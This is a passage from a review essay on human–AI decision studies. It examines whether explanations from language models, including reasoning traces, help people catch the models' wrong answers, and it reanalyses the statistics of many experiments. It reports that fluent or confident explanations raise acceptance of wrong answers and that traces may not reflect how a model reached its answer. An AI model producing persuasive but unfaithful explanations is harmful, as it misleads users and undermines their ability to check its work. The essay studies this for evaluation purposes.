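Fok and Weld draw the stricter conclusion that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The improvement they mean is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They compare the task of verifying an answer to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. It may take a very long time to discover whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by going through the connections one by one. Similarly, a route drawn through a maze lets a person check the solution without having to search for it.

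An explanation that lets a person recognise when the AI is right can make even a poor AI useful. In one of their examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the rest alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Most explanations in the research literature don't let people check whether the AI's answer is right. If an AI labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the highlighted words may look reasonable even though the reviewer disliked the film. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace settles where he was born. Both explanations are highlighted text, so their form can't be what makes one useful. On this view, whether an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its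 answer also doesn't matter much for a single decision.

In support, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five, the same five where they credit explanations with complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. In three other tasks, people and AI achieved this with or without explanations. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known. For example, two tasks used multiple-choice questions about long texts with explanations in prose, and Fok and Weld counted only the one with an interactive explanation as verifiable. The argument would be stronger if people who did not know the results had classified the tasks.

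The maze experiments, which are among the five, only partly support the argument. A drawn route allowed people to verify the suggestion at every level of difficulty, but it clearly reduced overreliance only on hard mazes. Written directions also contained everything needed to check the suggestion, and they did not help. An explanation therefore has to make checking much less work than solving the problem, not just make it possible. Fok and Weld partly accept this, since they describe verification as a matter of degree and say that making it easier can be enough. This version of their argument is close to the effort account with a high d and a low c, but it still leaves out L, even though the size of the bonus changed what people did.

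It is less clear whether verification is also necessary. An explanation can reveal that an answer is bad even if it could not have shown that a good answer was correct. For example, a system that diagnoses lung cancer might highlight a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld acknowledge such cases but consider them rare. Something similar may have happened with the book reviews.

### What would separate the accounts?

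The effort account has the best support, because it explains why the same kind of explanation helped in one maze and not in another. It explains harm less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an explanation of a law-school question takes about as much effort as answering the question. If c and d stay the same, the formula predicts no change in acceptance, but Bansal and colleagues reported that people accepted more wrong answers. The explanations must also have made the AI seem more reliable or made its errors harder to find. A weaker version of the presence account, in which some explanations raise p, could explain the increase. So could fluency, though the Eurovision experiment found no sign of it in people's decisions. Casolin and colleagues found that examples made an AI easier to understand but went with more reliance on its errors. That fits a combination of these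 accounts, since understanding a system does not necessarily help people check its answers.

One experiment could test several of these possibilities. Participants would see the same right and wrong answers with no explanation, an empty one or a persuasive argument, and earn either a small or a large bonus for each correct decision. Eiband and colleagues recommend an empty explanation as a baseline. If the mere presence of an explanation makes people accept answers, the empty one should raise acceptance almost as much as the persuasive argument. If people accept wrong answers because they don't bother to check, the large bonus should lower the false acceptance rate. If they check but can't find the flaw, the large bonus should make them spend longer on each answer but still accept the wrong ones. Asking participants, before they have had time to check, how likely the AI is to be right would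 measure p directly.

The effect of fluency should be tested separately, by comparing polished and clumsy versions of the same argument with the same error in the same place. To test whether an explanation helps people check an answer, Fok and Weld suggest a maze in which people must say which of three exits has the shortest route. They expect that drawing only the AI's chosen route would help little, because people couldn't compare it with the other two, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help.

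## Do explanations written by language models have the same effect?

Most explanations in past experiments were highlighted words, rules, examples or routes drawn on a maze. A language model writes a paragraph arguing for its answer, usually without being asked. The closest earlier equivalents are the short arguments that one of Bansal's team wrote by hand for the law-school questions. With those arguments, people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. A model's paragraph might have the same effect because it sounds convincing, or it might contain enough checkable facts to expose a mistake.

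### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true or false, and half of each person's claims were true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection of statements that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia and meant to fool other people. Verifying each claim took at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

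Five groups of 16 people took part. The first saw only the claims. The second read the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had ranked as most relevant. The third read a one-sided explanation, a short paragraph that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote from the same Wikipedia paragraphs, giving a verdict on the claim and reasons for it. The fourth read a two-sided explanation, in which ChatGPT argued in one paragraph that the claim was true and in another that it was false. The fifth read both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

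ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy on those claims and on the rest separately. Each claim has only two possible answers, so for people who saw the verdict, accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong is their error-detection rate. d′ and c come from applying the formulas given earlier to these group averages. For the groups that never saw the verdict, "accepting" it means reaching the same conclusion independently.

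| | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

People who read one-sided explanations caught only 35% of ChatGPT's errors, compared with 49% without help and the 50% expected from guessing. Si and colleagues describe the drop from 49% as significant, but given the spread they report, it is about 1.7 standard errors, which is significant in a one-tailed test but not in a two-tailed one. The gap between explanations and Wikipedia paragraphs is larger and better supported statistically.

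No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the drop from 49% to 35% reflects the combined effect of the two. The verdict alone might have misled people nearly as often.

Overall accuracy gave little hint of the problem. It was 74% with one-sided explanations and 73% with Wikipedia paragraphs, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claims. Which kind of help comes out ahead depends on p, the share of ChatGPT's verdicts that are right. Explanations beat the Wikipedia paragraphs when

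0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which is true when p exceeds 0.19 ÷ 0.27, or about 70%. At 78%, ChatGPT was just above that point. When the researchers had it judge the claims without the Wikipedia paragraphs, it was right only 59.5% of the time. If people had treated those verdicts in the same way, they would have been right on about 66% of claims with explanations and 69% with the paragraphs.

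People also checked claims faster with explanations, taking 1.0 minute per claim with a one-sided explanation and 2.5 minutes with the Wikipedia paragraphs. Someone with many unimportant claims to check might reasonably prefer the explanations. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they do not seem to have been more careful when ChatGPT was wrong.

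Two-sided explanations raised error detection from 35% to 56% but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims ChatGPT got right. Since d′ hardly changed, seeing arguments for both sides apparently made people less ready to agree with ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was right. Participants mostly said they had chosen the side with the better argument, and ChatGPT could argue well for the wrong side. For example, one false claim ranked Joe Torre third among baseball managers for career wins. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT's supporting paragraph repeated the claim as fact. In about a quarter of the cases the researchers analysed, ChatGPT reached the same conclusion in both paragraphs, despite instructions to argue each side, and people adopted that conclusion.

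The group given both explanations and Wikipedia paragraphs took 2.7 minutes per claim, so its members probably read the paragraphs. They still caught only 43% of the errors, compared with 54% for people who had the paragraphs alone. Each group had only 16 people, so chance could explain that difference, and differences of 0.2 in d′ mean little.

When people caught an error with only a one-sided explanation to go on, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that they noticed the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that confirmed it. In the other cases, people mostly guessed or relied on what they already knew.

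### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Two years later, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared answers that came with explanations to answers alone. The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions each, all with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", supposedly a prototype similar to ChatGPT. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Every participant saw right and wrong answers alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, and with both. The researchers prepared the explanations with GPT-4o and took the links from the search engine Perplexity.

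| | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the one people already believed. People therefore accepted many wrong answers even without an explanation, which left less room for explanations to increase that number.

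Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In their study, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. The evidence is firmer for right answers (p = 0.002). The rise for wrong answers is only about 1.4 standard errors if one treats the responses as independent. When the answer came with sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

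On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses cited no sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51, so people evidently could not tell them apart by quality. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28%.

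Sources had a different effect: when shown without an explanation, they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raising acceptance of right ones by 6. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which is not true of every link a chatbot provides. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. People rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they clicked, compared with 24% when they had links and ignored them. Because people chose whether to click, part of that gap may reflect who was already more careful or doubtful.

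Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, 83% of those with a consistent one, and 73% of those with none. With only three contradictory explanations, other differences between the questions may have affected these rates. But the figures suggest that the 4.6-point average understates how much a consistent explanation can mislead.

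To get an explanation for a wrong answer, the researchers asked GPT-4o why that answer was correct. They report that the results resembled what the model wrote when they simply asked it the question. But this method is close to telling a model to argue for a wrong answer, and the mistakes it makes without being asked to defend a wrong answer may be either more or less convincing.

### Longer explanations

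If readers judge an explanation by its appearance, a longer one should raise their confidence even when it does not help them spot errors. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this in experiments with 301 people. Each participant saw answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The models answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

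The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also generally too confident that the answers were right.

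In a further experiment, 179 people saw responses of three lengths. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest responses contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People became more confident with each increase in length, but the extra text did not help them tell which answers were wrong. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses with no reasons, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, those scores correspond to d′ values of about 0.14 and 0.25.

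These ratings measured confidence, which may not match what people do. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Even when they doubted the model, they lacked the knowledge to correct it. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

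Steyvers and colleagues also simulated explanations whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. These explanations improved people's confidence ratings but did not change the accuracy of their own answers. A warning that an answer is doubtful can help people reject it, but they still need a way to find the right one.

### Advice about used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 240 people who had all bought or evaluated used cars, though none did so professionally. Each participant looked at the photographs, specifications and asking price of 16 cars and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. They all received a verdict on each car from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time according to three automotive experts. Half also read a short explanation.

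The explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). Participants rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference chance could easily explain. d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.35, and c fell from −0.39 to −0.49.

Each person saw only about four pieces of wrong advice, so the estimate for wrong advice is less precise than the one for right advice. The 95% interval for error detection with explanations runs from roughly 32% to 44%. Mishra and colleagues also found no significant difference between the explanations' effects on acceptance of right and wrong advice. The results therefore don't establish that explanations helped with right advice and did no harm with wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the gain in accuracy as evidence that participants had become better at telling right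 advice from wrong.

Showing participants additional verdicts did clearly lower error detection. Half of them saw two more verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. These participants rejected wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the others. The whole effect came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed, where rejection fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had selected the cars so that advice was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed. Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation of the advice, even though both verdicts came from the same model.

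Participants judged 62% to 67% of the cars correctly, depending on what they saw. Someone who followed all the AI's advice would have scored about 75%. So explanations raised accuracy here largely by leading people to disagree with the AI less often, as in the invented example.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Physicians have more knowledge to test an explanation against, and several recent trials have given them wrong advice from language models. Most of these trials were designed to measure the harm done by the advice, so they provide little evidence of the explanation's own effect.

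Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the plan for one such trial in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

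The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice. If that loss fell entirely on the three cases with errors in the advice, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. Training evidently didn't protect the physicians from bad advice. But the two groups received the same kind of recommendation, differing only in correctness, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have resisted a wrong diagnosis better without an explanation. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge intended to reduce such errors rather than the effect of explanations.

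A wrong suggestion can sharply reduce people's accuracy even without persuasive prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing categories supposedly suggested by an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. The review calls it plausible that fluent text makes such errors more likely, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

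In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The standard format gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list format gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. The step-by-step format explained at length how the evidence led to one diagnosis.

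| | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists accepted right diagnoses | Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The results are given as ranges because the researchers reported separate figures for cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, 7.2 percentage points ahead of those given the standard format. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

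The acceptance figures support that conclusion only in comparison with the list. Radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with a step-by-step explanation as with the standard format. They accepted more of the right ones, much as the car buyers did. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote step-by-step explanations, which would help anyone who followed it. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format over the standard one, but the researchers found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

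The list's bad effect is surprising because it showed radiologists alternatives to the leading diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes physicians less likely to think of a sixth possibility. Unlike a two-sided explanation, a ranked list also need not contain any argument against its first entry. However, GPT-4 was wrong about different patients in each format, and those it got wrong in the list format may have had conditions that were harder to recognise.

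There is little evidence about how seeing a model's reasoning affects physicians. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer first and its reasoning afterwards. When the answer was biased, seeing the reasoning did not undo the harm, but the estimates were extremely imprecise.

### Did people become worse judges or more willing to accept?

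The experiments by Kim and Mishra and their colleagues allow the cleanest comparison, because some participants saw the same kind of answer without an explanation. In all three comparisons, adding an explanation made people readier to accept an answer but left their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about the same. The criterion c fell by 0.25 in Kim's experiment without sources, by 0.24 with sources, and by 0.10 in the car experiment, while d′ changed by +0.17, −0.05 and +0.08. These values come from group averages, which tend to understate how well individuals discriminate.

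Steyvers and colleagues found something similar when they varied only the length of the text. On present evidence, explanations written by language models have much the same effect as those in Bansal's beer-review and law-school experiments. Both make people more likely to agree with the AI, whether its answer is right or wrong.

The size of the harm is less certain. False acceptance rose by 4.6 and 8.7 points in Kim's experiment and by 2.3 points among the car buyers, but the margin of error for the car buyers would allow a rise of about 8 points, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The effect could also be smaller with cars because the buyers had some experience and could inspect the photographs and specifications themselves, whereas Kim's participants had based their answers mostly on what Theta provided.

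Explanations can improve overall accuracy even if they lead people to accept more wrong answers. At the acceptance rates in Kim's experiment, adding an explanation to a bare answer raises overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 30% of the time. That threshold rises to about 57% when people already have sources. Explanations are a poor choice when people are checking for rare but serious errors, because accepting more right answers doesn't make up for missing those errors.

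### Do results from older models still apply?

The models in these experiments range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and developers have since released more capable ones. Even a recent paper may test an older model. The radiologists' trial, for example, appeared in April 2026 but used GPT-4. Figures such as GPT-3.5's 78% accuracy on Wikipedia claims therefore don't show what a current system would score. A more accurate model gives people fewer wrong answers to accept, but it doesn't necessarily make each one easier to recognise, so the false acceptance rate may not fall.

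Wrong explanations could become harder to recognise if newer models contradict themselves less. Si's participants recognised 35% of wrong one-sided explanations as wrong, and self-contradiction accounted for 41% of those cases, or about 14 percentage points. If a newer model made the same errors without contradicting itself, and the readers who had relied on contradictions found no other reason for doubt, error detection would fall to about 21%. This is a projection from a small experiment, but Kim's figures on consistent and contradictory explanations point the same way.

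People may also check less carefully when errors are rarer. In most of these experiments, between 20% and 50% of the AI's answers were wrong. According to the effort account, someone whose AI is wrong once in a hundred answers has much less reason to examine each explanation, and might miss a larger share of the errors. But people have become more familiar with chatbots and their mistakes since Si's participants judged ChatGPT's claims in 2023, and some may have become more sceptical.

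Explanations from GPT-5.1, the most recent model, raised false acceptance the least. This is weak evidence that newer models' explanations mislead people less, because the task, the participants and the length of the explanations also differed from those in the earlier studies. Isolating the model's effect would require showing people an older and a newer model's explanations of the same wrong answers, and none of these experiments did that.

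## Does seeing a model's reasoning help people catch its errors?

Many recent language models write out a long solution, called a reasoning trace, before they give their answer, and doing so makes the answers more accurate. The trace also gives readers more to inspect than a short explanation does, since a wrong step may be visible even when the final answer looks plausible. But a long solution in the style of an expert may convince people who cannot follow every line.

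### What users see

Some models, such as DeepSeek's R1, show users their full reasoning trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A chatbot may also write an explanation after answering.

None of these texts necessarily records how the model produced its answer. An explanation written after the answer cannot have contributed to it, and a different model may have written it. A summary leaves things out, possibly including the faulty step. The trace influences the answer, because a language model generates each word from the text before it, but the model may not use the sentences as a reader would expect. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave correct answers after traces that made no sense to a reader.

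Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning a later one depended on. They took reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick out the sentence it depended on from four options. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In one example, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Deleting the earlier sentence that gave the distance made no difference, though the distance was also in the question.

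A reasoning trace is an argument for the model's answer, and it may not match the process that produced that answer. As Fok and Weld argued, an explanation can still help people catch errors if it lets them check the answer.

### Five ways of presenting an answer

Palod and colleagues compared all three kinds of text with the answer alone. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow a solution, but most could not have worked one out themselves. Each saw eight problems with R1's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

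Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only R1's answer, a second also saw its full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two saw explanations of R1's answers written by DeepSeek V3, one-sided for one group and two-sided for the other. The first two columns and the last come from the paper, and d′ and c are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | c | Wrong answers among those accepted |
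|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (measured by d′) with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and they were best with the full trace. People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations made people accept more answers whether or not they were right, and that only the two-sided explanation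 helped people tell the difference. The researchers also say that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary did both too, by smaller amounts.

The trace and the one-sided explanation both made people more willing to accept answers. The trace also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, enough to keep them from accepting more wrong answers. The one-sided explanation helped less with this, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 4 points.

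However, these differences are small for an experiment of this size. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups' false acceptance rates has a standard error of about 7 points. Neither the 4-point rise with one-sided explanations nor the 7-point fall with two-sided ones is distinguishable from chance. The gains in d′ could also be due to chance. The largest gain (0.42, with the trace) and the average gain across all four kinds of explanation are each about 1.6 standard errors. There is somewhat stronger evidence that traces and one-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers, since both increases slightly exceed two standard errors.

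Even these estimates are optimistic, because they treat every judgment as independent. Each person judged answers to eight problems, four that everyone saw and four that varied. Two of the shared problems had wrong answers, so those two account for half of all judgments of wrong answers.

The two-sided explanation may have worked mainly by avoiding the effect of a one-sided argument. Compared with the one-sided version, it lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as in Si's fact-checking experiment, and the threshold for accepting an answer stayed close to that of people who saw only the answer. The case against an answer could also be general enough to cast doubt on any answer. For a calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the case against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd, but identified none in the solution.

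People's knowledge of a problem also seems to have mattered. When they said they could not solve it, 47% of their judgments were correct with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. When they said they knew the answer immediately, 80% were correct with the answer alone and 64% with the trace. A trace may help people who know little about a problem and distract those who could have relied on their own knowledge, but these subgroups are even smaller than the groups in the table.

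### What "false trust" measures

Palod and colleagues base much of their argument on false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong (last column of the table). They write that traces and explanations written afterwards increased false trust compared with no explanation, but false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. In a footnote, they attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. The other groups had the same limitation, so the more natural reading is that explanations of every kind helped a little.

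This share and the false acceptance rate can move in opposite directions, as in the earlier invented example. With the one-sided explanation, people accepted more of the wrong answers, but false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9% because they also accepted many more of the right ones.

### Traces that people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the traces, even though the model wrote only the traces before answering. A developer who chose a display by these ratings would pick the one-sided explanations, which had the highest false acceptance rate in the experiment.

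The percentages in the paper are detailed enough to reconstruct the number of judgments behind the ratings of traces:

| | Trace rated helpful | Trace rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 55 of 62 (89%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 43 of 51 (84%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Correct judgments | 56% | 67% |

People who found a reasoning trace helpful almost always accepted the answer, even when it was wrong. They were no more accurate than people who found the trace unhelpful, and may have been less accurate. People found about half of the traces for wrong answers helpful, so feeling that they had understood the reasoning was a weak guide to whether the answer was right.

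This does not show that helpful traces caused the mistakes. People rated each trace after giving their verdict, so those who had already accepted an answer may have rated its trace more favorably. The pattern also did not hold for two-sided explanations, where people were right 64% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 51% when they did not.

### Which flaws do readers notice?

A model's reasoning can expose a wrong answer only if people notice the flaws in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in a model's reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 people saw one image with a short scenario, the model's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable, and its reasoning. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

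People flagged 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that skipped an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations with no planted flaw. With a flag counted as the positive response, these rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.75 for omissions. Omissions, the flaw people missed most often, were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that models had produced without tampering.

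Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39%. Someone who would have flagged half of the explanations in neutral wording would flag about 38% in confident wording. This estimate combines sound and flawed reasoning, so the wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general without making real errors harder to see. Confident wording had no clear effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the model.

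These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the question prompted people to look for errors. The study measured whether they noticed flawed reasoning, which is not the same as rejecting a wrong answer. On a moral question, someone can find a flaw in the argument and still agree with the conclusion.

### Does a clearer layout help?

If readers miss errors because a trace is long and dense, a better layout might help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school arithmetic problems. One group read the solutions as plain text. The others could step through them as highlighted text, lines of simple code or a diagram of connected steps. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, pointed to the faulty step.

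| | Correct judgments | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions that each person saw were wrong, so someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. The first column therefore can't show whether the interactive layouts made people better at telling right solutions from wrong ones or only more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because suspicion alone doesn't lead anyone to the right step, although a more suspicious reader will look for a faulty step more often and so find more of them. The paper also gives exactly the same test result for accuracy, finding the faulty step and response time, which can hardly be right for all three, so the statistics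 need checking.

A later experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers found no such benefit. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided a model's solutions into self-contained steps and let people click on a step to see which others it relied on. Eighty people each checked four arithmetic solutions, two of which contained the model's own mistakes. People given this layout rated it more useful and easier to use than the other group rated ordinary step-by-step text. But they judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary text, a difference that was not significant.

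The interactive layout may also have made people less likely to catch any error at all. Only 13 of the 37 people who used it recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary text. The gap is about 21 points, or nearly two standard errors. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the layout's benefits, since the model's output was about three times as long in the new format, partly because of the formatting code. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, every group saw the same underlying solution.

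*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of organising a model's reasoning, all written by GPT-5. Fifty people judged solutions to arithmetic, factual or logic problems, and some of the solutions contained a planted error. The table shows which format people preferred overall, how often they located a planted error, and how often they reported an error in a sound solution.

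| | Preferred by | Planted errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

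The plain format did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred the plan. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that people's preferences don't reliably indicate which format helps them check.

The false alarms only weakly support that conclusion. Each person judged each format once, and the percentages match 2 false alarms in 26 judgments for the plain format and 5 in 24 for the smaller problems. The 38-point gap in locating errors between the plain format and the plan is harder to attribute to chance. Participants also saw all six versions of the same problem, so they could have found an error by comparing them. GPT-5 had solved every problem correctly before the researchers planted the errors, so the experiment tested whether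 people could find a bad step, not whether they would accept a model's own wrong answers.

Plain text had the worst results in one of these experiments and the best in another. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues changed only the presentation of the same reasoning, whereas Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, which changed the reasoning itself. A layout that makes each step easier to check may help, as the effort account predicts, but adding structure can also add text to read.

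### More confidence, little more accuracy

Seeing a model's reasoning might also help people learn how it behaves, so that they know when to doubt it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted how it would answer a related one. They did this first without an explanation and then with one, which was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer.

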